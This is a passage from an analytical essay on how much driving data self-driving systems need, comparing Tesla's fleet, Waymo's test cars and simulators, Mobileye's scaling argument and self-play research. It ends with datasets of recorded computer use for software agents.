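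A teleoperation centre could not afford to use only three of every million hours it recorded. Tesla can, but only because each discarded hour costs it almost nothing. If handling each recorded hour cost a tenth of a cent, a usable hour would cost $333, more than the estimate for teleoperation at American wages. This is why the triggers run in the car, where they can reject an hour of driving before Tesla pays to move or store it.

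Tesla's recordings are almost free, but the project is still expensive because the company has to pay for engineers, labellers, storage and computers. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the company had two training clusters in Texas with a combined capacity of more than 205 megawatts. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development and $4.73 billion on capital projects in the third quarter. Those sums also cover factories, new vehicles and humanoid robots, so they can't be used to calculate a price per mile.

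### Seventeen billion miles

*Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) gives FSD mileage as 6 million miles for 2021, 670 million for 2023 and 4.25 billion for 2025. The latest cumulative total, for November 2026, is over 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17.1 billion miles), from 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026), a one-line repost of a Tesla statement about "assisted driving". That probably means FSD, because the total fits the earlier counts. The total was 10.1 billion miles in May, so the fleet would have had to average about 38 million miles a day since then, up from 29 million in the spring. Subscriptions grew by about a third over roughly the same period.

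The software drove these miles and drivers stepped in at the difficult moments, so they are closer to the practice attempts that Physical Intelligence used for π∗0.6 than to demonstrations. The demonstrations come from the miles that people drive themselves.

Only some of the FSD miles involve hard driving. Nearly 3.8 billion of the first 10.1 billion were on city streets, and the rest were mostly on highways, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026).

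In a July 2016 plan, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected worldwide regulatory approval of unsupervised driving to take about 6 billion miles. Tesla's cars had driven more than that on FSD by the company's October 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. In January 2026, after missing a promise to release unsupervised FSD in 2025, Musk said that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the fleet passed that mark in the spring and that Tesla had still not released unsupervised FSD to customers.

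The first figure was about convincing regulators and the second about training the model. Musk didn't explain how he arrived at either. Electrek also pointed out that the fleet had driven only about 7 billion miles by December 2025, so if 10 billion were required, the promised 2025 launch had never been possible.

### The driverless service

Tesla has been better at building a robotaxi service than at predicting when it would do so. The table lists Musk's promises, and its account of what happened comes from Tesla's update, The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, Internet Info Agency (2026) and Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

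| Date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A pilot with 10 to 12 cars began in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | By July 2026 they served parts of a few cities, often on the outskirts |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin, and service in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, by the end of 2025 | By July 2026 Tesla served seven areas, six of them with some unsupervised rides |
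| During 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars by the end of 2025 | Tesla moved the date to late 2026 at the earliest, and in October 2026 to "somewhere around Q2 next year" |

On the October 2025 call, Musk also said that a software update would make millions of existing Teslas self-driving, according to the transcript in CapEdge's *TSLA* (2025). Tesla has since acknowledged that cars with its older Hardware 3 computer can't run the unsupervised version. Tesla can collect data cheaply from cars that customers bought years ago, but those cars still have the cameras and computers they were sold with.

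The service is nevertheless real and growing fast. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by July 2026 and 1 million by 3 September (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026). The total was nearly 2 million by the end of September. In one week of October, they drove 558,000 miles, while Waymo's averaged 3.9 million a week in the second quarter (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026).

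On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that the company didn't say whether this includes supervised rides. It may well include them, since otherwise weekly mileage would have had to keep growing by nearly 20% a week after mid-October to reach 10 million. A crowd-sourced tracker put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles.

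Tesla's robotaxis include the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. Most of the robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still had a safety driver in each car as of its July update.

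It is harder to tell how much safer the extra miles have made FSD. Tesla claims that cars using it have seven times fewer collisions than the US average, but this measures the software together with a person ready to take over. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from Motorhead, a critic's newsletter, argues from NHTSA's crash reports that safety is getting worse. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which airbags deployed rose 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere from a year earlier. But FSD mileage appears to have roughly tripled over the same period, so these figures alone don't show that FSD became less safe.

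### The long tail

Tesla has collected nearly free recordings for a decade, but it still requires customers to watch the road. The usual explanation is the long tail, meaning the many kinds of event that are each rare but together cause most remaining failures. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), by two leaders of the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives examples such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic and an aeroplane on the road.

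Suppose there are 10,000 such kinds of event, each happening once in a billion miles, and the software fails at all of them. It will then fail about once every 100,000 miles. Completely fixing one kind would remove only a ten-thousandth of the failures, and even a fleet driving a billion miles will probably encounter that kind no more than once.

If an event happens once every N miles, collecting k examples takes about k × N miles of driving. The next table shows how long it takes to collect 1,000 examples, first for Tesla's US fleet at 30 billion miles a year, then for a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, which was about Waymo's pace in spring 2026.

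| One event every | Miles needed | Tesla's US fleet | Smaller fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 1 billion | 12 days | 5 years |
| 100 million miles | 100 billion | 3.3 years | 500 years |
| 10 billion miles | 10 trillion | 333 years | 50,000 years |

The size of Tesla's fleet is a huge advantage in the first two rows of the table, but in the third the wait is far too long for either fleet. The waits in all three rows are correct only if the car recognises every example. If the triggers catch only one in ten, each wait is ten times longer. It is also hard to write a trigger for something nobody has thought of.

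However, a model doesn't need 1,000 examples of every situation. One that has learned to avoid pedestrians, fallen bicycles and people kneeling by the road may also avoid a fallen motorcyclist, even if it has never seen one. The main uncertainty in any estimate of how many miles are enough is how far models can generalise in this way.

### How many miles a test needs

Rare events also make it slow to prove that a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how slow in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Suppose human drivers have r fatal accidents per mile. If a self-driving car is exactly as dangerous, the probability that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as people, its testers need this probability to be 5% or less:

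**e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r**

Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their fatality rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the cars' actual fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

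This calculation is about testing. It would apply equally to a car that had learned to drive from a single mile of data, so it can't be used to estimate how much training data a model needs. The 17 billion FSD miles can't count as test miles because a person was supervising. Strictly speaking, the software also has to stay the same throughout the test, but Tesla updates it often.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, reported "zero notable incidents" in the company's first 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). The same formula, which divides the miles by three, gives 95% confidence that such incidents happen less than once every 127,000 miles. US police record a crash about once every 526,000 miles, according to RAND, so 380,000 miles were far too few to show that the cars were safer than human drivers,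 even when measured by ordinary crashes.

### Mobileye's case against relying on scale

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that collecting more data removes rare errors too slowly. They start from a data scaling law in which error falls as the number of samples raised to the power −α, where α is typically 0.1 or less. With α = 0.1, cutting the error by a factor of 10⁴, from one in a hundred to one in a million, takes (10⁴)^10 = 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

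They explain the small exponent by the long tail. Rank the kinds of event from commonest to rarest, and suppose that the i-th has a probability proportional to i^(−β). After n samples, the model has seen few events that are rarer than about one in n, and the total probability of those shrinks as n^(−(β−1)/β). For β = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2. Mobileye's result also allows for uncertainty, since there are several good ways to handle most situations and a recording shows only one. This halves the exponent:

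**α = (β − 1) / 2β = 0.1**

Their other objection is to what training optimises. A model trained to minimise its average error has little reason to learn about the fallen motorcyclist, because the event hardly affects the average. Yet a car that gets it wrong will get it wrong every time. Mobileye therefore proposes "scenario boosting", which trains the model on the kind of situation it handles worst:

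**minimise over θ: max over s of E[loss of model θ on variations of scenario s]**

An in-house AI agent called Meteor looks for those situations:

1. Meteor examines one of the model's mistakes and suggests a cause. For instance, the model may overlook pedestrians whose legs are hidden.
2. It searches an indexed collection of millions of hours of driving with phrases such as "torso visible, no legs".
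3. It tests the model on what it finds. If the model does much worse than usual, the failure is systematic and not a one-off.
4. It adds these examples to the training data. If there are too few, a video generator makes more, for example with the same scene at night or in snow.

The averaging in the formula prevents one mislabelled clip from dominating the training, which could happen in the older boosting method that inspired this one.

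Mobileye sells driving systems to other carmakers and doesn't have a fleet like Tesla's, so it benefits if customers believe that choosing data cleverly works better than collecting more miles of driving. The post gives no figures for how much Meteor has reduced errors. The 10⁴⁰ figure also depends heavily on α. The same improvement would take 10⁸ times as much data if α were 0.5, and 10⁴ times as much if α were 1.

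Those who expect fleet scale to suffice can cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more data and computing power eventually beat specialised engineering. They can also argue that a large enough fleet will eventually encounter situations that nobody would have thought to search for or generate. Xue expects large-scale deployment to cover the unusual cases. Tesla's progress also seems faster than Mobileye's exponent implies. Its cumulative FSD mileage has grown about 200-fold since the end of 2022, which with α = 0.1 would have cut errors by only 41%. In that time, the software went from needing constant supervision to driving half a million miles a week without a monitor. Tesla also changed its models and computers, so the added data explains only part of the improvement.

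In practice, the two companies' methods are more alike than the argument implies. Tesla's triggers already select rare moments, and Mobileye lists mining rare events from fleets among the methods that help. Meteor adds an agent that decides what to look for, but Tesla could build one too, and it has far more driving data to search.

Waymo criticises Tesla's strategy more directly, calling developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", as Lambert reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026). Waymo competes with Tesla, but its record supports the criticism. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel, less than 2% of Tesla's FSD total that November. Yet it was driving about seven times as many driverless miles a week as Tesla drove in its best week of October.

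## Waymo: a paid test fleet and simulation

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had no customers driving its cars when it began, so it hired safety drivers. They drove some of the miles themselves and supervised the software for the rest. Waymo also moved much of its testing and training into simulation. Its driverless taxis now collect data while carrying paying passengers, but the company took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public.

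### Seventeen years on the road

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone on public roads in Austin |
| December 2016 | The project becomes a separate company, Waymo |
| Late 2017 | Waymo tests cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel |
| December 2018 | A paid taxi service opens near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides there to the general public |
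| September 2026 | The driverless service reaches 14 cities |

Waymo most recently expanded its driverless robotaxi service to Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, relayed in Herger's (2026) blog post *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and only dozens in some of the newer cities. The fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so each car averages roughly 150 miles a day.

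Waymo's miles fall into three types, and its published totals for them come from different years.

| Type of mile | Total | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving on public roads, nearly all with a safety driver | 20 million | January 2020 |
| Driverless | 271 million | June 2026 |
| Simulated | More than 15 billion | Spring 2020 |

As of 2020, Waymo had simulated about 750 miles for every mile its software had driven on a road. At the current pace, its driverless cars would have driven more than 320 million miles in total by the end of September 2026.

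### What the money paid for

Google spent $1.1 billion on the project between 2009 and 2015, according to a filing in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. Waymo then raised about $27 billion, some of it from Alphabet, in rounds announced in 2020, 2021, 2024 and February 2026. Alphabet also funded Waymo in the years in between, but it reports Waymo's results together with those of its other smaller companies. These accounts don't separate spending on data from spending on cars, maps, engineers, depots or remote staff.

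The cost formula gives a rough estimate of the data's share of Waymo's budget. The largest set of human driving that Waymo has described is 447,000 hours long. Suppose a safety driver earns $30 an hour and works 1.5 hours for each hour recorded, and a $150,000 car records for 7,500 hours, or $20 an hour. If every recorded hour is usable, each costs 30 × 1.5 + 20 = $65, and the whole set costs about $29 million. If Waymo recorded ten hours for each one it kept, the set costs $290 million, about 1% of the money raised since 2020. The pay and equipment figures are guesses, and the estimate leaves out maps and the software that finds objects in the recordings, but the drivers' time would have to cost many times more to become a large part of the budget.

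Time needn't have been a serious obstacle either. A hundred cars, each recording 40 hours a week, would produce 447,000 hours in 112 weeks. If only a tenth of the hours were usable, Waymo would need a thousand cars to collect 447,000 usable hours in the same time.

Passengers now pay for some of Waymo's data collection. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to report that Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that its cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. Empty cars can record as much data as full ones, but they earn no fares. Goldberg points out that people also log in remotely to guide the cars when something unfamiliar happens. Like Ambi, Waymo combined learned models with conventional engineering.

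### ChauffeurNet and the limits of pure imitation

Waymo tried imitation learning early and found that it wasn't enough. For *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a model on about 60 days (1,440 hours) of continuous expert driving, excluding highways and long periods when the car stood still. Other software turned the sensor data into a map viewed from above, which showed the road, the planned route, the traffic lights and a box for each road user. The model received this map instead of camera images and only had to predict where an expert would drive next.

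Even so, the model learned a shortcut. An expert driver slows down before reaching a stop sign, so the model could predict the stop from the car's recent speed without using the sign. That cue was missing when the model drove by itself, because no expert had begun to slow the car. The researchers hid the car's past movements in half of the training examples, which forced the model to use information about the road.

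The imitator then handled stop signs and ordinary lanes in simulation, but its errors compounded in harder closed-loop tests. When the researchers started the car off-centre on a curve, it failed to recover in any of the 20 trials. When they parked another car by the roadside, the imitator hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

DAgger would have put an expert back in the loop to label such positions. Bansal and colleagues created them from recordings they already had:

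1. Take a stretch in which the expert drives along the middle of the lane.
2. Move the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, and turn it by up to 60 degrees.
3. Draw a smooth path through the new position that starts and ends where the original did.
4. Train the model to follow this path back to the lane, giving each such example a tenth of the weight of a real one.

Some of the altered paths run into other cars or off the road, which the experts never did. The model therefore needed a reason not to copy them, and the researchers added penalties. The one for collisions is

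**Collision penalty = (1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)**

The map is W squares wide and H squares high. B is the probability that the model's car will cover a given square, and O is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. The sum grows as the predicted car overlaps more with other road users. A similar penalty discourages leaving the road. In the final version, half of the training examples used only these penalties and similar signals, not the expert's path.

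The final model recovered in all 20 curve trials. It hit the parked car in only 10% of the parked-car trials, some of which gave it too little time to react. It did less well behind a slow car, where it sometimes tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road. It also drove a real car, though the researchers did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

By October 2018, Waymo's cars had driven 10 million miles, so the company presumably had more than 60 days of expert driving available. The improvement came from changing what the model learned from the same recordings. The method worked because a short calculation can produce a sensible path back to the middle of a lane.

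### Training on the difficult tenth

Most of Waymo's recorded driving, like Tesla's, is uneventful. A Waymo team examined a random sample of the company's data for *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). In about half of it, nobody else on the road was moving, and in another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to matter.

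The team wanted to find the difficult scenes without testing each new model on every recording. Waymo already ran its experimental driving software through recorded scenes in simulation and logged collisions and near misses. The team trained a second model on about 5,600 of these bad outcomes and 80,000 good ones to predict from a recording how likely driving software is to have a collision or near miss there. They then used this model to score more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into ten-second scenes, and divided the scenes into ten equal groups by difficulty.

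The table shows how driving models did in simulation after training on different parts of this data. The figures are percentages of test scenes, and a failure means a collision, leaving the road or leaving the planned route.

| Training data | Collisions | Left the route | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.46 | 1.38 | 3.33 |
| Random 10% | 1.50 | 1.34 | 3.28 |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15 | 1.14 | 5.91 |
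| Hardest 10% | 1.23 | 1.33 | 3.10 |
| 10%, with difficult scenes becoming more common during training | 1.25 | 1.19 | 2.92 |

The last model, trained on a tenth of the data, had about 15% fewer collisions than the one trained on everything. Training only on the hardest scenes also reduced collisions, but it made the car worse at easy scenes. Training on the random tenth worked as well as training on the full dataset, so the other 12,600 hours added nothing that the team could measure. By that standard, only a tenth of the hours were usable, and at the estimated $65 per recorded hour, each usable hour would have cost $650.

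Waymo might not have been able to record only a tenth as much, because the team needed the recordings before it could rank them, and the ranking relied on earlier software failing in them. Bronstein and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide where to send cars and which recordings to store, which would save money on later collection. They also tested only one kind of model, and a larger one might have learned more from the rest of the recordings.

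### How far more data helps

Waymo's later research suggests that larger models do. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used the 447,000 hours mentioned above, which cover 5.6 million miles, all driven by safety drivers. The team wanted good demonstrations, so it excluded every mile in which software did any of the driving.

The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model saw five seconds of a scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. As in language models, the error depends on both size and data:

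**L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants. A model that is too small can't use more data, and a large one with little data wastes its capacity. The team looked for the best balance at each of seven computing budgets and found that

**best N ∝ C^0.63 and best D ∝ C^0.44**

where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The team summarises this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the data. At any given budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it used far more data for its size. The researchers suspect that this is partly because so much driving is uneventful.

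When size and data grew together in this way, the error followed

**L(C) = a · C^b + L∞**

with b negative. L∞ is a floor that more computation can't get below. Part of it probably reflects the unpredictability of other people, but it may also come from the limited data, the heavy overlap between examples, or the simplified description of each scene.

The team then gave the models a route to follow and let them drive in simulation for 30 seconds. A test counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled much further or less far than the human driver. Failures fell steadily as computation grew, in a curve of the same shape. This is the best evidence in driving that scaling up imitation improves closed-loop results, though the measure counts harmless differences in pace as well as crashes. The researchers caution that the range of computation they tested was too narrow to establish a scaling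 law.

The team also trained models only on the other road users in its recordings and tested them on predicting Waymo's car. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by safety drivers. Waymo's driverless taxis now cover nearly nine times the study's mileage every quarter, surrounded by human drivers. If the ratio held for these recordings, one quarter's recordings would be equivalent to 10 to 15 million demonstrated miles, without the cost of safety drivers, but nobody has published a test of this.

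### When prediction improves and driving doesn't

The chip company Nvidia got a less encouraging result. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. These models worked from camera images and predicted the car's own path over the next three seconds. For the smaller of two models, the error at the end of that path followed

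**Error = 0.543 + 1.358 · x^(−0.396)**

Here x is the number of hours of data, and the error is scaled so that the model's error after 16 hours equals 1. At 8,192 hours it was 0.58. Lowering it by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. The exponent is much better than the 0.1 that Mobileye assumes, but the curve's floor of 0.543 is only about 7% below the last measured error, so on this curve no amount of driving would lower that error by 10%.

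The floor depends on the model as well as the task. A larger model reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192. At $65 an hour, the 273,000 hours would cost about $18 million, so a developer would do better to try a larger model first. The real requirement may be higher than 273,000 hours, because the same type of curve, fitted to the smaller datasets, predicted 4,793 hours for an error that took 8,192 to reach.

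Naumann and colleagues also had the models drive on two simulated stretches of highway with little traffic. The distance they drove before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about a kilometre. The other 7,936 hours kept improving the predictions but made no difference to the driving. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) likewise reports that prediction error followed a power law in the amount of data, while closed-loop performance did not. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that adding rare scenes helped more than adding random ones in the 2024 study.

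A model's prediction accuracy can differ from how well it drives for several reasons. Prediction tests start each example from a position that a human driver reached, so a model that can't recover from its own drift may still get an excellent score. They also average over all examples, and 92% of Nvidia's data was simple lane keeping. Finally, they measure distance without regard to consequences, so stopping half a metre short on an empty road counts the same as passing half a metre too close to a cyclist. ChauffeurNet had already reported an extreme case, in which the pure imitation model predicted the experts' paths more accurately than the final model but drove far worse.

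Several differences could explain why Waymo's models improved in both. They received a clean description of the scene, while Nvidia's had to interpret simulated images after training on real ones. Nvidia's team altered the training images to narrow the gap between the two, without success. Waymo also increased model size along with data, and at each moment its software generated 128 possible plans and favoured one close to the rest, which would avoid many odd mistakes. Baniodeh and colleagues credit their simple design and their decision to change only scale. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which factor mattered most.

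### Waymo's simulators and world model

Waymo's simplest simulations start from a recording of a real drive. Software replays the scene for a few seconds, then gives the model being tested control of the car. The car may brake earlier or take a different path than it did in the original drive, so the software recalculates what the car's sensors would detect at each step. Other road users move as they did in the recording.

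Replaying recorded road users becomes unrealistic once the simulated car does something that should have changed their behaviour. If it stops where the safety driver didn't, a recorded driver may hit it from behind. In their closed-loop tests, Baniodeh and colleagues therefore replaced some of the recorded road users with models that react. But those models learned how people drive by imitating recordings, so this kind of simulator needs recordings from real roads for both the scene and the behaviour of the people in it.

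In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator that depends less on finding a real example of a scene first. The Waymo World Model adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from large amounts of video to generate scenes that a user can move through. Waymo's version produces camera images and matching data from lidar, the laser sensor its cars use to measure distance. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and traffic, or send the car down a different path from the one it took. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

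Simulation addresses part of the long tail of rare events, since an engineer can request a hundred simulated scenes with elephants in an afternoon. Waymo still needed recordings from its own cars to adapt the model to its sensors, since web video contains no lidar. It also needs real events to check the simulated ones against, because a simulated elephant can look convincing without moving like a real one. For the rarest events, Waymo has few or no real examples.

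### Learning to drive with no human driving

Self-play dispenses with demonstrations altogether. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe how a team at Apple trained a driver in a simulator called Gigaflow, using only copies of itself as traffic:

1. The simulator fills 38,400 small worlds with up to 150 road users each. They drive on eight artificial maps, which the program stretches and flips for variety.
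2. Each road user gets a destination and sees nearby lanes, lights and vehicles, but not where the others are going.
3. One network with 6 million parameters controls all of them. It earns rewards for reaching destinations and penalties for collisions, running red lights, drifting out of lane and harsh movements.
4. The program varies the size of these rewards between road users, so that some drive cautiously and a few drive recklessly.
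5. Reinforcement learning makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. The program skips up to 80% of the moments, in which nothing surprising happened.

The network drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the whole run. Waymo's safety drivers cost about $5 per mile, by the estimate above.

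The resulting driver beat the best specialised systems on three public benchmarks, two of which use scenes from real roads. On the one built from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team examined every collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the driver's fault. In Gigaflow itself, with every road user set to drive safely, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That is further than American drivers go between police-recorded crashes, but those drivers have to deal with real traffic.

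The training used no human driving or real maps, but the team had to choose rewards that reflected people's knowledge of good driving. The driver never controlled a real car. In simulation it received the positions of other vehicles directly, with some noise. A real car would need a system for recognising them, which the team expects to require much more realistic simulation of sensors. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a later attempt to build on the approach for use in the Estonian city of Tartu, which didn't match Gigaflow's performance.

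So much simulated mileage may not be necessary. *CaRL* (2025) reports a driver that trained on a thousandth as much simulated experience as Gigaflow and scored 93.1 on one of the benchmarks, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8. It learned among conventional simulated traffic rather than by self-play.

A more serious weakness is that copies of one driver can settle on habits that suit each other and alarm everyone else. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, corrected this with very few demonstrations. They trained a small imitator on human driving, then ran self-play with an added penalty:

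**Total loss = self-play loss + λ · (difference from the imitator's choices)**

The constant λ sets how strongly the imitator influences the driver. The imitator only has to favour the habits that people expect. It doesn't have to drive well, because self-play teaches the driver to avoid crashes. The table shows how often each method caused a collision in 10,000 recorded scenes that it hadn't trained on.

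| Method | Human driving used | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with imitator | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with imitator | 3 hours | 0.6% |

Half an hour of driving, combined with about 60 years of simulated experience, worked better than imitating 2,500 times as much driving. Collisions were also milder with the imitator, as 2% involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 23% without it. However, the combined method left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for plain self-play.

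The method relied on more real driving than the half hour, because its maps, starting positions and destinations came from Waymo's public recordings, which had to be collected by driving on real roads. The people in the tests were also replayed from recordings, so they couldn't react to the car. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to a real street.

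## Recordings of people using computers

For a software agent, the closest equivalent of a robot demonstration is a screen recording saved with the user's clicks and keystrokes. It is easier to make in some ways, because the recorder is a program and an agent can press the same keys as a person. The web also has millions of hours of screen video without recorded inputs, so software has to infer them, as it does with head-camera video from wearable capture.

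### Video PreTraining: inferring actions from video

OpenAI showed in 2022 that a small set of recordings with inputs could make a much larger set without them usable. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, did this with the game Minecraft:

1. Contractors played a modified version of the game, which saved the video along with their key presses and mouse movements.
2. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which watches a clip and works out what the player pressed at each moment.
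3. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos on the web. A filter removed footage with logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode, leaving about 70,000 hours.
4. The inverse dynamics model labelled this footage with the inputs it inferred.
5. The team trained a second model to play by imitating the labelled footage.

The two models predict the same thing from different information:

**Inferring an action: P(a_t | o_1, …, o_T)**

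**Choosing an action: P(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)**

Here a_t is the action at step t, o_t is the video frame at that step, and T is the last frame of the clip. The inverse dynamics model can use later frames, so if the player's inventory opens in the next frame, it can infer that the player has just pressed E. A model that is playing can't look ahead, so it has to predict what a person would want to do. OpenAI says this is why imitation needs far more data. The inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right on new recordings after training on about a hundredth of the data an imitator needed.

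The contractors earned $20 an hour, so about 4,500 hours of recordings cost $90,000. The project spent $160,000 on contractors in total, including for data it never used. The 1,962 hours account for about $40,000 of this, or 57 cents for each hour of web video they made usable. Paying people to record 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million. The project probably could have spent less than $40,000. In a test on part of the web video, the results stopped improving once the inverse dynamics model had trained on about 100 hours of recordings, which cost $2,000. A later inverse dynamics model for games, open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*, trained on 267 hours.

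After training on the web video, the model could chop down trees and turn them into planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. The team then trained it on 420 hours of contractors building houses, which cost about $8,000. After this training, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make stone tools, but it made stone tools only if it had first trained on all 70,000 hours of web video.

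The hardest goal was a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The team had a model that had first learned from video practise with reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute games. This came to more than 200,000 hours of game time, about three times the length of the video. The model then made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games, compared with 12% for people, and an iron one in more than 80%, compared with 57% for people. A model that practised without first learning from video achieved almost nothing.

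### AgentNet: adding reasons to recorded actions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, recorded people doing office work, browsing and other everyday tasks. Their AgentNet dataset contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, such as inserting a table into a slide. The annotators were students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies, and they used their own computers:

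1. A recorder runs in the background. It saves the screen video, the mouse and keyboard inputs, and the accessibility tree, which is the structured list of buttons and text that screen readers use.
2. The annotator does a task, reviews the recording and describes the goal. The guidelines ask for more than 15 steps, and reviewers reject tasks with fewer than 5.
3. Software merges thousands of small events into actions such as "type this text". A task has 18.6 of these on average.
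4. The software pairs each action with the screen just before it. For a click, it goes back to before the mouse started moving, because otherwise the cursor would already be on the right button and give the answer away.

Annotators completed about ten tasks an hour. The work took six months and cost about $20,000, or roughly $9 an hour.

A model trained on 27,000 trajectories of recorded actions alone succeeded at only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a real desktop. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning behind each action. Claude compared the screens before and after a step to see whether the step was wrong or unnecessary. It then wrote a short inner monologue in which it recalled earlier steps, noted any mistakes and reasoned toward the action the person took. The agent didn't train on the wrong steps, but did train on the reasoning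 and actions that corrected them. This gives the agent examples of recovery, which ordinary demonstrations often lack. The reasoning cost about 60 cents a task and brought the total cost to about $32,000.

With this reasoning and some other changes, such as more screenshots of earlier steps, the score rose to 18.5% with the same number of trajectories. A model trained on 7,000 of them scored 9.8%. Most of the added recordings came from Windows and macOS, while OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, so the skills carried over between operating systems. The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the test, the best result for an open model at the time. It also trained on 8,000 trajectories that other AI models produced, so its score isn't due only to the recordings of people.

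### FDM-1: 11 million hours of screen video

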